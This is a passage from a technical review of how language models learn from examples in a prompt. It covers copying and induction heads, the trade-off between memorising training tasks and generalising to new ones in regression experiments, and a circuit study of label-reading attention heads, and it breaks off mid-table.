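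The researchers then gave both models five demonstrations of each of 34 tasks that call for a new answer, such as naming a country's capital. The HAPAX model averaged 19.5% and the standard model 20.6%. Some of these tasks have few possible answers, so a demonstration may contain the right one. Without such demonstrations, the HAPAX model scored 22.1% and the standard model 15.1%. Part of the standard model's original score must have come from copying, and its tendency to copy seems to have hurt it once the answer was no longer in the prompt. The accuracies are low and the main comparison rests on one training run per model, but a larger pair of models showed a similar trend. So a model does not seem to need a reward for exact copying to learn to produce new answers from examples.

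This result also affects how to read *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (Chen, Luo and Pan, 2026), which traced copying back to particular documents. The study used influence functions, which estimate how much a result would change if one training sample counted for more or less, to examine induction heads in small models with 14 to 160 million weights. The most influential samples were highly repetitive: typesetting code, XML, database entries and even meaningless repeated strings. When the researchers retrained the models to check these estimates, removing high-influence samples, up to 10% of the total, delayed the heads' appearance, and duplicating them sped it up. Random changes had little effect.

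A measure of in-context learning rose and fell with the heads. However, it compares the loss late in a long text with the loss near the start, and Şahin and colleagues found that measures of this type mostly reflect copying. So the retraining results are strong evidence about where copying comes from, but much weaker evidence about few-shot learning. Even for copying, the repetitive samples mainly affected how fast the heads developed, since the heads ended up about as strong without them.

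### New tasks from known parts

Hahn and Goyal (2023), in *A Theory of Emergent In-Context Learning as Implicit Structure Induction*, propose that a model can handle tasks that never occurred in its training text because they are new combinations of familiar parts. Practice at continuing patterns does not by itself explain this ability. In their theory, a grammar generates each document as a tree of operations, which might include "name the capital of this country" or "do the same for every item". Operations can apply to different objects, and the result of one can feed into another. The latent tasks are all those that can be built from these operations, whereas GINC has a fixed list of five concepts.

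Suppose the training text often gives people's countries of birth and often gives countries' capitals, but never lists people with the capitals of their birth countries. A prompt could still ask for that combination:

```
Charles Darwin: London
Mahatma Gandhi: New Delhi
Mark Twain: Washington
Marie Curie:
```

Three known operations explain the whole prompt: find the person's country of birth, find its capital, and repeat for each person. If the lines were unrelated, each would need its own explanation. As the list grows, the shared explanation becomes more probable relative to the separate ones, so an ideal predictor comes to favour "Warsaw".

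Hahn and Goyal measure the complexity of a tree $\tau$ by its number of nodes, $D[\tau]$. A tree's prior probability is at least $e^{-\rho D[\tau]}$ for some constant $\rho$, so a more complex task may be rarer, but only up to this limit. Now take a series of prompts for one task, with no demonstrations in the first, one in the second, and so on up to $n-1$. On average, the total number of wrong answers over the series is at most of the order

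$$R_n + D[\tau_\phi]$$

where $\tau_\phi$ is a tree that expresses the task. The other term, $R_n$, is the iteration complexity, which measures how much more complex the description becomes when the operation applies to $n$ objects instead of one. If $R_n$ grows more slowly than $n$, the error rate must approach zero as the prompt gets longer.

A simplified argument shows where the bound comes from. If the predictor's top answer is wrong, it gave the right answer a probability of at most one half, so the penalty is at least $\log 2$, or 0.69. For a predictor that averages over tasks by Bayes' rule, the expected total penalty for not knowing the task in advance is at most the negative logarithm of the task's prior. If that prior is one in a million, the limit is 13.8, so the predictor makes fewer than 20 mistakes on average, however long the series. The prior shrinks at worst exponentially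 as the tree grows, so the number of mistakes grows at most in proportion to the tree's size.

The guarantee depends on the language having a compact way to repeat an operation. Lists provide one, and so do sentences like "Ann ordered tea, Bob coffee and Carol juice". An ordinary context-free grammar can't apply one operation to a series of different objects, so its $R_n$ is infinite for any $n$ above one and the bound provides no guarantee.

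The theorem describes an ideal predictor with unlimited data and capacity. Its constants are unspecified, so it can't be used to make numerical predictions about a real model. Hahn and Goyal also trained transformers on artificial text of this compositional kind. The models learned a range of tasks from demonstrations, including tasks that combined skills that never occurred together in the training data.

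### Which documents help with reasoning

There is some evidence that reusable procedures matter for models trained on real text. *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Ruis, Mozes and colleagues, 2024) estimated how much each of 5 million training documents influenced the answers of two models, with 7 and 35 billion weights. For factual questions, the answer appeared among the 500 most influential documents 55% of the time with the smaller model and 30% with the larger. For simple mathematical problems, the figures were 7.4% and zero.

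The documents that influenced mathematical answers often showed a method. For problems about the slope of a line, documents with a formula or program for calculating slopes ranked among the 100 most influential for 16 of 20 questions with the smaller model and for all 20 with the larger. A document that influenced one slope problem also tended to influence others with different numbers. This fits the idea that models learn operations they can apply to new objects.

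But the prompts had no demonstrations, so the study concerns procedures, not how models infer them from examples. The researchers also did not repeat the pretraining without the influential documents. They sampled only a small part of the training data, so they could have missed rare documents with the answers. Comparisons between finished models are weaker evidence still. *Not-Just-Scaling Laws* (Liu, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) related the training data of 92 open models to their benchmark scores and found that 15–25% code gave a reasonable balance between language and programming tasks. Those models differ in many other ways, and the correlation does not isolate learning from examples.

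### Exposure and practice

A document can contain a definition that a model doesn't need to use. *From Copying to Composition* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models use definitions, with prompts about invented words. Each prompt defines endings for "small", "big", "one" and "many", shows three of the four combinations and leaves the fourth for the model to complete. If "big" is *-or*, "one" is *-um* and "many" is *-nak*, the right form of "wug" for "big many" is *wug-or-nak*. A model that copies the ending of the most similar example, "big one", produces *wug-or-um*.

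Ordinary pretraining teaches some models to combine the definitions, but slowly. Of 17 models, eight clearly preferred the right form, six preferred the copy and three were in between. OLMo-2-7B, a model with 7 billion weights, started to choose the right form more often than chance after about 1.5 trillion tokens. It could not write that form without a list of options until about 3.6 trillion tokens.

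The researchers then trained a smaller model further on different kinds of text. The model kept copying after a billion tokens that included natural passages in which a term is defined and later used. It stopped when they replaced 3% of the training text with artificial documents that define endings and then ask for them. Within 50 million tokens, the probability of the copied answer, relative to the right one, fell from 0.82 to almost zero. This is probably because a model can often predict a term's later use in natural text without the definition, but needs the definition to answer the artificial questions.

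In another experiment, training improved results on some tasks but not others. A language model rewrote real documents as exercises that define a label or rule and then test it. Training on these exercises, rather than on the original documents, raised accuracy on three classification datasets with made-up labels by 17.6, 17.2 and 3.7 percentage points. It did not improve results on the word endings. If training usually transfers this narrowly, broad few-shot ability would require text with many kinds of pattern. The parallel structures that Chen and colleagues found vary widely, from repeated phrases and page formats to facts such as a basketball player's name followed by the player's position.

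### DNA instead of language

Data other than human language also has such patterns. In *Genomic Next-Token Predictors are In-Context Learners*, Breslow, Mishra and colleagues (2025) tested Evo2, a family of models trained mainly to predict the next nucleotide in DNA sequences. They wrote 100 rules that turn one string of eight bits into another, for example by reversing it or flipping every bit. They encoded 0 and 1 as two randomly chosen nucleotides for Evo2 and as two randomly chosen digits for Qwen3, a family of language models.

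In both families, each doubling of the number of examples raised accuracy by roughly the same number of points. With 128 examples, the Evo2 models with 7 and 40 billion weights exceeded 40%, and the largest Qwen3 model tested, with 14 billion weights, reached nearly 35%. Always guessing the most common output in the prompt did worse and did not improve with more examples, so the models must have used the relation between inputs and outputs.

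These scores show that a model can learn to infer rules from examples without training on human language. They don't show that Evo2 is a better learner than Qwen3, because the prompts resemble Evo2's training data, which consists of long strings of a few symbols, and text rarely looks like that. Qwen3 got only 12.5% on the rule "repeat the input", which it follows easily when arrows and line breaks separate the examples.

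The statistics of the data may still matter, because genomes, like text, contain repeats and recurring motifs. Artificial data is a better test of whether they do. In *Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data* (2026), a model trained on sequences generated through self-play, with no human text, improved on six in-context tasks, including reversing a string and finding the largest number. Training on sequences from random context-free grammars helped mainly with recalling paired items, and training on a very general mixture of computable sequences helped little with any of the six tasks.

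## Why do models learn to solve unseen tasks when memorising would fit the training data better?

Every training set contains a finite number of tasks, so a predictor that matches the training distribution exactly gives every other task a prior of zero. This memorising predictor is optimal when every task is one of those seen in training, and it has the lowest possible training loss. Yet trained models often behave more like the generalising predictor, which is optimal when tasks come from the wider distribution from which the training tasks were drawn. Such models do well on new tasks, even though their training loss is higher than the memorising predictor's.

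### Two stored sources and a new one

Suppose that text consists of four symbols and that all the training documents came from two sources. Each source draws its symbols independently with these probabilities:

| | a | b | c | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source 1 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Source 2 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.7 |

A prompt from a new source begins "c c c". Both stored sources give this a probability of 0.001, so the posterior probability of each stays at one half. The memorising predictor therefore averages the two rows of the table, which gives a probability of 0.40 each to a and d, and 0.10 to c. A thousand more c's would leave this prediction unchanged.

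The generalising predictor instead assumes that a source can have any four probabilities that add up to one, all equally likely in advance. Averaging over all these sources gives a rule called add-one counting. After $t$ symbols from an alphabet of $K$, the probability of symbol $s$ is

$$p(s) = \frac{\text{count}(s) + 1}{t + K}$$

After "c c c", the probability of c is 4/7, or 57%.

If the new source produces c 70% of the time and each other symbol 10% of the time, the expected penalty for the next symbol is 2.03 for the memorising predictor and 0.98 for add-one counting. On the training sources, memorising does slightly better. After "a a a" from source 1, its expected penalty is 0.94, compared with 0.98 for add-one counting. The training loss includes this small advantage but not the large disadvantage on new sources, because no training document comes from one.

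### In-context linear regression

Most experiments on this question replace text with numbers. *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?* (Garg, Tsipras and colleagues, 2022) introduced the standard set-up, in-context linear regression. Each prompt has a hidden list of coefficients $w$, its latent task. The prompt lists inputs $x$ with their outputs $y = w \cdot x$, and the model has to predict the output for one more input.

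Each input had 20 numbers. The transformer had 9.5 million weights and trained on 32 million prompts, each with newly drawn coefficients. On a scale where always answering zero gives an error of 1, the model's error on new coefficients was 0.02 after 20 examples and 0.0006 after 40. Least squares, the best method for this problem, needs 20 examples to get the answer exactly right.

Garg and colleagues also tested whether the model could be looking up stored coefficients. Even the closest of the 32 million lists would have left an error of about 0.2. They then trained a second model with only 10,000 lists. The closest of these would have left an error of about 0.5, but the second model's error was similar to the first's. The model must therefore calculate its answer from the examples. Because the data had no noise, a predictor that had memorised the 10,000 lists could have identified the right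 one after an example or two. The second model therefore learned the general method even though memorising would have fit its training data better.

### How many tasks are enough?

Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023) varied the number of training tasks in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*. They drew $D$ lists of coefficients, one per task, from a Gaussian distribution and used only those in training. Each input had $d = 8$ numbers, each prompt had up to 16 examples, and the outputs included noise with variance $\sigma^2 = 0.25$. Inputs and noise were new in every prompt, so a model could memorise the tasks but not the prompts.

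Both ideal predictors estimate the coefficients and multiply them by the new input. The memorising predictor averages the stored lists $w^{(1)}, \dots, w^{(D)}$, with more weight on those that fit the examples:

$$\hat{w}_{\text{mem}} = \sum_{i=1}^{D} \pi_i\, w^{(i)}, \qquad \pi_i \propto \exp\!\left(-\frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\sum_j \left(y_j - w^{(i)} \cdot x_j\right)^2\right)$$

The generalising predictor is ridge regression, a version of least squares that pulls the estimate towards zero:

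$$\hat{w}_{\text{gen}} = \left(X^\top X + \sigma^2 I\right)^{-1} X^\top y$$

Here each row of $X$ is one example's input, $y$ lists the outputs, and $I$ is the identity matrix. The formula doesn't include any stored tasks.

In one dimension, a task is a slope. Suppose the stored slopes are 1 and 2, and a prompt with the new slope 3 contains the examples (1, 3) and (2, 6). The squared errors add up to 20 for slope 1 and 5 for slope 2, so the memorising predictor puts nearly all its weight on slope 2. Ridge regression estimates a slope of 15/5.25, or 2.86. For an input of 3, the memorising predictor gives 6 and ridge regression gives 8.6, while the correct value is 9.

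Raventós and colleagues trained transformers on 128 million prompts each. With up to about 64 training tasks, the models matched the memorising predictor on those tasks and did poorly on new ones. With more training tasks, their predictions moved towards those of ridge regression. These models did much better on new tasks than the memorising predictor, but their training loss stayed above the minimum.

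The researchers then doubled and quadrupled the number of prompts per task. With up to $2^{14}$ (16,384) tasks, the extra data moved the models away from ridge regression, as one would expect if it encouraged memorising. With $2^{15}$ (32,768) tasks or more, it moved them closer to ridge regression on both old and new tasks. The threshold lies between these two numbers.

Raventós and colleagues tested whether imprecise memorisation could explain the transformer's success on new tasks. They replaced each stored task in the memorising predictor with a cloud of similar tasks and chose the cloud width that worked best on new tasks. The transformer still did better. The threshold also roughly doubled each time the dimension doubled, from about $2^{14}$ tasks at dimension 8 to $2^{15}$ at 16 and $2^{16}$ at 32. But the number of tasks needed to have one near every possible task grows exponentially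 with dimension, so the models can't have relied on a close match.

A smaller transformer had a lower threshold, between $2^{11}$ and $2^{12}$ tasks. Making it wider or deeper raised the threshold, though widening the larger model made no difference. Weight decay, which pulls a network's weights towards zero during training, lowered the threshold but made the predictions less accurate. These results suggest that limits on what a network can store help it to generalise. They don't explain why a network that can't store every task learns ridge regression rather than some other imperfect solution.

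### Abilities that appear and then fade

With an intermediate number of tasks, a model can first approach the generalising predictor and then move towards the memorising one. This loss of the ability to solve unseen tasks is called transience. According to *Softmax ≥ Linear* (2025), researchers usually detect it by testing a model throughout training on prompts that it can answer only from the context. Accuracy on these prompts rises and later falls, even though the model keeps improving on its training tasks.

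Raventós and colleagues measured how many training steps their small model took to come closest to ridge regression before moving away from it. That number grew roughly as $D^{0.47}$, where $D$ is the number of tasks, so doubling the number of tasks delayed the turning point by about 40%. With more than 1,024 tasks, they found no turning point in 2 million steps.

Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, found the same pattern in a different kind of data. They trained two-layer transformers on sequences from ten-state Markov chains, where the next state depends only on the current one. A general rule for predicting the next state is to count which state has followed which in the sequence so far. Models trained on fewer than about 94 chains memorised them without ever learning this rule, while models trained on several hundred learned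 it abruptly and later lost it.

### A trade-off between loss and complexity

Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, explain the sequence by treating training itself as Bayesian inference. The two hypotheses are the memorising and the generalising predictor, and the trained model's output is a weighted average of theirs. After $N$ training steps on $D$ tasks, the log-odds in favour of memorising are

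$$\eta = \gamma N^{1-\alpha}\, \Delta L(D) - \Delta C(D)$$

$\Delta L$ is the amount by which memorising lowers the training loss. $\Delta C$ is the extra complexity of memorising, calculated from the compressed size of the code and data each predictor needs, raised to a power $\beta$. A list of stored tasks grows as tasks are added, while the ridge regression program stays the same length. The weight on the memorising predictor is $1/(1+e^{-\eta})$.

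At the start of training, $N$ is small and the complexity term favours the generalising predictor. Evidence for memorising accumulates with each step and eventually outweighs that preference. The two predictors have equal weight at

$$N^* = \left(\frac{\Delta C(D)}{\gamma\, \Delta L(D)}\right)^{1/(1-\alpha)}$$

If $\alpha$ were 0.5, for example, doubling the complexity gap would make this point come four times later. More tasks also make the two predictors more alike, which shrinks $\Delta L$ and delays the point further. The formula therefore implies that the time until memorising takes over grows faster than the number of tasks, and Wurgaft and colleagues found this faster growth in their models.

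They tested the theory on linear regression, on a classification task and on drawing coloured balls from urns. The urn task is the four-symbol example with more sources. For each of 72 experimental conditions, they fitted only $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\gamma$, using part of the data from 11 training runs. The formula closely reproduced the transformers' predictions, even at training steps and numbers of tasks not used in the fit. In linear regression it explained 97% of the variation on average. Networks with wider feedforward layers memorised more, and their fitted $\beta$ was smaller, which means a weaker penalty on complexity.

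The theory explains a lot with three numbers, but those numbers are fitted to the behaviour they explain. It also assumes, without explaining why, that models prefer simple solutions. Compressed file size is a rough measure of what is simple for a transformer, and in three of the classification conditions the researchers had to multiply the generalising program's size by five to get a good fit. Some models also stopped moving towards memorising earlier than the formula implies. Gradually lowering the learning rate sometimes corrected this, but the effect depended on small details of the training.

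### Counting the parameters

Cagnetta and Christensen (2026), in *In-Context Learning Before Specialisation*, calculate how much data each solution requires, with no fitted parameters. Their random topic model has $D$ topics, each a fixed, randomly drawn list of probabilities for $K$ words. Each document consists of $T$ words drawn from one topic, and the training data has $N$ documents. They call the memorising predictor "specialised" because it stores the topics rather than the documents.

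Specialising lowers the loss because an ideal predictor with the topics built in needs only about $\log D$ words to identify the right one, and its excess loss then shrinks exponentially. Add-one counting has to estimate the topic from scratch, so its excess loss after $t$ words is still about $(K-1)/(2t)$.

The learner must first find out what the topics are, however. They contain $D(K-1)$ free probabilities, and a standard result in statistics says that estimating them from $NT$ words leaves an average excess loss of about

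$$\frac{D(K-1)}{2NT}$$

A learner can therefore specialise only when the number of training words is well above $DK$.

Add-one counting requires much less. Apart from the final division, it is a linear function of the word counts, and a linear map from $K$ counts to $K$ probabilities has $K^2$ parameters. Learning them costs about $K^2/(2NT)$. The number of topics doesn't matter here, because documents on every topic teach the same rule. Let $G$ be the average amount by which add-one counting beats a uniform guess. The rule becomes worth using once the cost of learning it drops below $G$, which happens at about

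$$N = \frac{K^2}{2TG}$$

documents.

One of their experiments used a vocabulary of 32 words, 512 topics and documents of 128 words. $G$ is about 0.23, so the general rule starts to help at around 17 documents. $DK$ is 16,384 words, or 128 documents, and specialising requires well over that. At 1,280 documents, the penalty for having to estimate the topics has fallen to about 0.05 per word. The general rule comes first whenever $D$ is much larger than $K/(2G)$, which here is about 70 topics.

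Cagnetta and Christensen trained one-layer transformers on many such datasets. When they plotted the loss on familiar topics against $NT/DK$, the curves for different vocabularies and numbers of topics coincided. The loss on new topics fell at a data size that did not depend on the number of topics, then rose again near $NT = DK$. In another experiment, with 64 words, a model trained on 32 topics did worse on new topics than a uniform guess, while a model trained on 8,192 topics came close to add-one counting on both familiar and new topics.

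The result for specialising is a limit on any learner, since no learner can estimate the topics from too little data. The $K^2$ argument is less secure because it assumes that the learner fits a linear map, and the theory does not prove that a transformer's training works this way. The argument is supported by its match with the measured curves.

### An unfinished version of memorising

Both of these theories treat the general solution as a competitor to memorising. In *You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning*, Turnbull and Simon (2026) argue that the general solution is an early stage of memorising. They study kernel regression, which makes a prediction for a new prompt based on its similarity to each training prompt. The measure of similarity is fixed, so the method can't develop new internal features or circuits. It tends to learn the simple polynomial parts of a function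 before the complicated ones.

In linear regression with a limited set of tasks, the function it is learning is the memorising predictor. The first useful part multiplies the average of the training coefficients by the new input. The next has degree three, because each of its terms multiplies three numbers from the prompt:

$$\Big(\sum_i y_i\, x_i\Big) \cdot x_{\text{new}}$$

Since $y_i$ is roughly $w \cdot x_i$, the sum of the $y_i x_i$ points roughly towards $w$ if the inputs are spread evenly in all directions. In one dimension, with slope 3, each $y_i x_i$ is three times the square of the input, so the average is close to 3 when the squares average 1. This works for any slope, stored or not. The higher-degree parts depend on finer statistics of the training tasks, and they pull the estimate towards the nearest stored task.

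A model that has learned the memorising predictor only up to degree three therefore approximates ridge regression. On this account, the ability to solve unseen tasks fades when the model stops underfitting. Turnbull and Simon confirmed this sequence in networks with fixed random features, where error on new tasks was lowest once the networks had learned the degree-three part and rose as they learned the higher-degree parts.

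Attention can easily compute the degree-three rule. *Solvable dynamical model of in-context learning* (Bai and Huang, 2026) analyses a single attention layer without the softmax and shows that, with long prompts, one setting of its weights implements this rule and solves new regression tasks perfectly.

With short prompts, the rule is much less accurate. For $L$ examples in $d$ dimensions, it captures only a fraction $L/(L+d+1)$ of the ridge solution, or 64% for 16 examples in 8 dimensions. The transformers that Raventós and colleagues trained in that setting came very close to ridge regression, so they must have computed something more. Turnbull and Simon suggest that networks that can learn features learn a helpful degree-five part earlier than the kernel theory implies.

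A simple cut-off also does not easily explain what happened when Raventós and colleagues drew their tasks from a Laplace distribution, which has heavier tails than a Gaussian. Models trained on enough tasks again approached the best predictor for the underlying distribution. That predictor depends on the heavy tails, so a model that used only the mean and spread of the tasks would not find it.

### Is it the number of tasks or their statistics?

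According to all three theories, models learn the general solution first because it is simpler, but the theories differ in how they measure simplicity and in how they explain the delay in memorising.

| Theory | Why the general solution is simpler | What postpones memorising |
|---|---|---|
| Wurgaft and colleagues | A shorter program | More tasks; the delay grows faster than their number |
| Cagnetta and Christensen | Fewer parameters to estimate | More topics; the data required grows in proportion to their number |
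| Turnbull and Simon | A polynomial of lower degree | Tasks whose statistics are close to Gaussian |

The two growth rates are compatible because they come from different experiments. Wurgaft and colleagues followed models through training with new samples at every step. Cagnetta and Christensen trained a separate model for each dataset size and recorded its loss at the point where the model did best on familiar topics.

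The kernel theory differs more sharply because it implies that training on a few well-chosen tasks should be enough for a model to solve unseen ones. Turnbull and Simon picked four tasks in three dimensions with an average of zero and the same spread in every direction, which places them at the corners of a regular tetrahedron. A network with random features trained on these tasks learned to solve new ones almost perfectly from prompts of 96 examples. It had not started to memorise after a billion training prompts, though according to the theory it eventually would.

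They then trained 12-layer transformers on three sets of 256 tasks each. The sets had the same mean and spread and differed mainly in kurtosis, a measure of how heavy a distribution's tails are. With ordinary Gaussian draws, the model approached ridge regression and then memorised. With the kurtosis reduced to 30% of its original value, memorising began later. With the kurtosis removed, the model was still generalising when training ended.

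The number of tasks can't explain this difference, because it was always 256. Program length probably can't either, since lists of 256 tasks should compress to about the same size. In most other experiments, the number of tasks and their statistics change together, because the more tasks a researcher draws from a Gaussian, the more Gaussian the set becomes. The earlier thresholds may therefore partly reflect the statistics of the tasks.

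*The Effect of Training Task Diversity on In-Context Learning* (2026) defines diversity by the low-dimensional subspaces that the tasks occupy, rather than by the number of tasks. It proves that training on tasks that are diverse in this sense can lead to generalisation in regions where the training distribution has zero density. In *In-context Learning of Single-index Targets* (2026), raising the number of tasks from 24 to 192 narrowed the gap between old and new tasks, both for a kernel method and for a model that learns features. The kernel method improved on the new tasks but lost accuracy on the old ones, while the feature-learning model mainly improved on the new ones. So learning features may not be necessary for generalising, but it seems to reduce the loss of accuracy on old tasks.

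The speed of learning also matters. When Gibson and colleagues slowed only the part of the network that learns to count transitions between states, the model needed roughly twice as many chains to learn the general rule, up from 94. When they sped up memorising by telling the network which chain each sequence came from, that number rose about tenfold. Slowing one part doesn't change what the network can represent or what the data contains, so the outcome also depends on which solution develops faster early in training.

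### Does more training always lead to memorising?

Cagnetta and Christensen call transience "inevitable" as the amount of data grows, unless something restricts the learner, such as its size or training budget. The memorising predictor minimises the loss, so an unrestricted learner eventually learns it. Real networks may or may not reach that minimum.

Raventós and colleagues concluded that models do not memorise their training tasks when the number of tasks is above a threshold. Over 2 million training steps, models above the threshold kept getting closer to ridge regression, and their learning curves resembled those of a model that saw new tasks in every prompt.

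Wurgaft and colleagues dispute this. In their regression experiments with 256 and 512 tasks, the models moved closer to both ideal predictors, but approached the memorising one faster. They argue that after very long training, such models would probably turn away from ridge regression. Their measurements show that a model can get closer to ridge regression while its tendency to memorise grows. But the later turn away from it is an extrapolation, and 512 tasks is far fewer than the 16,384 or more at which Raventós and colleagues placed the threshold for their larger model. The formula from Wurgaft and colleagues also allows an exception. If there are so many tasks that the two predictors give nearly the same answers, $\Delta L$ approaches zero and the time until memorising takes over approaches infinity.

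Gibson and colleagues propose that a network can store only a limited number of chains well enough to benefit from them, and that above this limit it would keep the general rule indefinitely. As the number of chains rose, the network kept the general rule for much longer after learning it, and the steep trend suggests that this time becomes infinite at about 7,000 chains. The share of chains that a model memorised also fell, and a straight line through those results reaches zero at about 5,000. In a simplified version of the network, removing one layer from the part that retrieves stored chains lowered the limit by a factor of ten.

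This limit is also an extrapolation, and the loss in the largest experiments was still falling slowly when training stopped. But it fits the other findings fairly well. A network ends up memorising if both its capacity and its training are unlimited, but a given network may never reach that point if it has too many tasks to store or its training stops early enough.

### How far this applies to language models

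Raventós and colleagues called their models "non-Bayesian" above the threshold because they did not match the best predictor for the training tasks. But ridge regression is also a Bayesian predictor, with a prior that covers all possible coefficients. Wurgaft and colleagues therefore argue that whether the models are Bayesian depends on which prior one assumes, and that a preference for simple solutions during training can favour the wider prior. On this Bayesian account, a model can infer what process produced a prompt even if that process never occurred in its training data. The GINC models may have failed on new concepts because they had trained on only five, a number at which the models in the other experiments memorised.

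Applying the thresholds to language is much harder. As Raventós and colleagues point out, it is unclear how to divide web text into tasks and count them, and nobody knows the kurtosis of such tasks. Most of the toy experiments also make every task equally common, whereas some tasks in text are vastly more common than others. If the data requirement applies to each task separately, a language model should have enough text to specialise on common tasks but not on rare ones, so it would use stored solutions for some prompts and general rules for others. This is an inference, but it agrees with Chan and colleagues' experiment on labelled images, in which a model memorised common classes and used the context for new ones.

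The effect of size is also hard to explain, because larger networks memorised more in some of these experiments, yet larger versions of GPT-3 tended to benefit more from examples. This may be because web text contains far more tasks than any of the GPT-3 models could store, so the larger ones used their extra capacity to learn better general rules. Nobody has yet tested this explanation on text, but it is consistent with the results of Garg and colleagues, in which larger models learned new functions better when every training prompt had a new one.

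Raventós and colleagues advise increasing the variety of tasks along with the amount of data when training language models. Below their threshold, more data on the same tasks made the models worse at new ones. If text behaves the same way, a model trained for longer on a narrow range of documents could improve on those documents while becoming worse at learning from a prompt.

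## How does the network use examples within a single pass?

The theories so far describe what a good predictor should output after a prompt, but not how a network computes it. Gao and Gao (2026), in *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, traced the computation for one simple task, labelling short sentences with invented words. Their prompts look something like this:

```
The train was late and the seats were dirty -> bar
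We laughed all the way home -> foo
My phone broke on the second day -> bar
Our teacher had endless patience -> foo
The room smelled of damp ->
```

The answer is "bar". Nothing in pretraining links that word to bad experiences, so a model can learn the link only from the prompt. The researchers studied the base models Qwen3-4B, SmolLM3-3B and Llama-3.2-3B. The results below are for Qwen3-4B unless another model is named. They measured the margin, the log-probability of the right label minus that of the wrong one, in nats (units of the natural logarithm). A margin of 2 nats means the right label is about seven times as probable as the wrong one.

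### Patching and ablation

Activation patching shows which parts of a network carry a piece of information. Researchers run the model on the prompt above and on a second prompt that is identical except for a cheerful last sentence, so that its answer is "foo". They then run the model on the first prompt again, but replace the output of one part, such as an attention head, with that part's output from the second run. If the answer moves towards "foo", that part carries information about the last sentence.

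Ablation tests whether a model's performance depends on a particular component. Gao and Gao replaced an attention head's output with its average over many prompts, which removes information specific to the current prompt. For comparison, they did the same to random heads from the same layers, since ablating any head might lower performance.

### From the examples to the answer

By the upper layers, each label token encodes both its own identity and the class of the sentence before it. The identity comes from the token itself, and about twenty heads in the middle layers add the class by attending from the label back to its sentence.

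At the final arrow, other heads compute the class of the new sentence. Two of them account for 40% of the effect of changing that sentence's class. About ninety upper-layer heads, called readers, then compare the new sentence's class with the class stored at each label and copy the labels whose stored class matches. The new sentence's class shapes the reader's query vector, the stored class shapes the key, and the label's identity shapes the value.

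To separate the effects of keys and values, Gao and Gao changed the prompt in two ways. Swapping "foo" and "bar" throughout moved the margin by 7.18 nats, and patching only the label tokens' values in nine upper layers reproduced 86% of that change. Replacing an example sentence with one of the opposite class affected the margin through the keys instead. For the eight most selective readers, patching the keys lowered the margin by 0.55 nats, while patching the values raised it by 0.10. Substituting a different sentence of the same class had almost no effect.

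On prompts with twelve examples, the margin was about 0.7 nats. Ablating twenty readers lowered it by 0.74 nats, while ablating twenty random heads changed it by only 0.02. No single reader accounted for more than 0.09 nats. This is partly because no head adds more than 0.2 nats directly to the answer, so a large margin needs many heads. But with seventeen of the twenty readers removed, amplifying the other three made up for only part of the loss, so the readers must differ in the information they carry.

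### A gate that opens when labels repeat

Most text contains no labelled examples, so a model that always copied a label after an arrow would often be wrong. Qwen3-4B gave the right label about 20% of the time with one example per class, 60–80% with two, and 96% with six. Sixteen heads in the early layers detect whether a label has already appeared, and later heads collect this signal at the final arrow.

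The signal affects the readers through the softmax. Attention weights must add up to one, so a reader with nothing to copy still has to attend to something, and these heads attend to the first token of the prompt. Suppose that $n$ of $N$ labels match the new sentence's class. Let $L$ be the match score of those labels, with zero for the other labels, and let $R$ be the combined weight of all other tokens, including the first. The share of attention on matching labels is then

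$$m = \frac{n e^{L}}{n e^{L} + (N - n) + R}$$

Suppose 6 of 12 labels match, $e^L$ is 3, and $R$ is 12. The share is then 18/36, or 50%. If $R$ is 72 instead, the share falls to 19%. The repeat signal works mainly by lowering $R$. In prompts where no label repeated, one reader put 91% of its attention on the first token. Adding the signal artificially cut this to 37% and raised the margin by 0.58 nats. Only a quarter to a third of that rise went through the queries of the twenty main readers, and how the signal produced the rest is unknown.

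To find out why a gate would develop, Gao and Gao trained small transformers from scratch. A gate appeared only when the training prompts without repeated labels had unpredictable answers, so that copying from them never helped. Pretrained models may have learned something similar from text, where a repeated label is evidence of a consistent pattern. In the earlier example, each nationality similarly raised the odds that the text was a list.

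The reader heads favour recent labels. Another two dozen heads, the "brakes", offset that preference by lowering the score of the most recent label. Ablating the brakes raised the margin by 1.39 nats, compared with 0.22 for random heads, but the model then favoured whichever label came last. The brakes work only on average. Even with them intact, reordering the examples moved the margin by more than a nat on half of the prompts.

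### How much the circuit explains

When one example sentence changed class, patching the outputs of twenty readers reproduced 60% of the change in the margin. Patching reproduced about half of the change in Llama and all of it in SmolLM3. The gate is much weaker in Llama, which gave a label on 67% of prompts without repeats, compared with 10% for Qwen.

In a stricter test, Gao and Gao kept only the heads they had identified and replaced the outputs of all other heads at the final arrow. With 79 heads, between 50% and 60% of the margin remained. With 189 of the model's 1,152 heads, the margin was larger than in the full model, while random sets of the same size failed. The 189 heads are therefore enough to read the stored labels, and the excluded heads normally reduce the margin. The test left the label tokens untouched, so it does not show that these heads are enough to store the classes.

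Several predictions failed. The attention formula, fitted to prompts with twelve examples, worked on prompts with one example per class but not on prompts with eighteen. In the calculation above, going from 6 matching labels out of 12 to 9 out of 18 should raise their share of attention from 50% to 56%. The measured share hardly grew (from 18% to 19% in one reader), as if each head had a fixed amount of attention to divide among the matching labels. The researchers also expected fine-tuning on prompts with many examples to strengthen the brakes, but it made the readers more important and left the brakes unchanged. They predicted that removing the seven late heads with the largest direct effect would worsen the model's predictions by 0.3 to 0.5 nats, but the measured effect was 0.16 nats, with an error margin that included zero.

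### Flipped labels from 0.6 to 8 billion weights

When labels are ordinary words, their meanings can compete with the examples. Gao and Gao labelled sentences with natural words, such as "animal" and "food", and then swapped the two. Half the sum of the natural and flipped margins is the part that follows the examples, and half the difference is the part that follows the words' meanings. These are the results for four Qwen3 base models, in nats:

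| Weights | Natural labels | Flipped labels | Part that follows examples | Part that follows meaning | Brakes on meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 2.18 | −0.03 | 1.07 | 1.10 | 1.73 |
| 1.7 billion | 3.30 | 0.14 | 1.72 | 1.58 | 2.06 |
| 4 billion | 5.40 | 0.35 | 2.87 | 2.52 | 3.61 |
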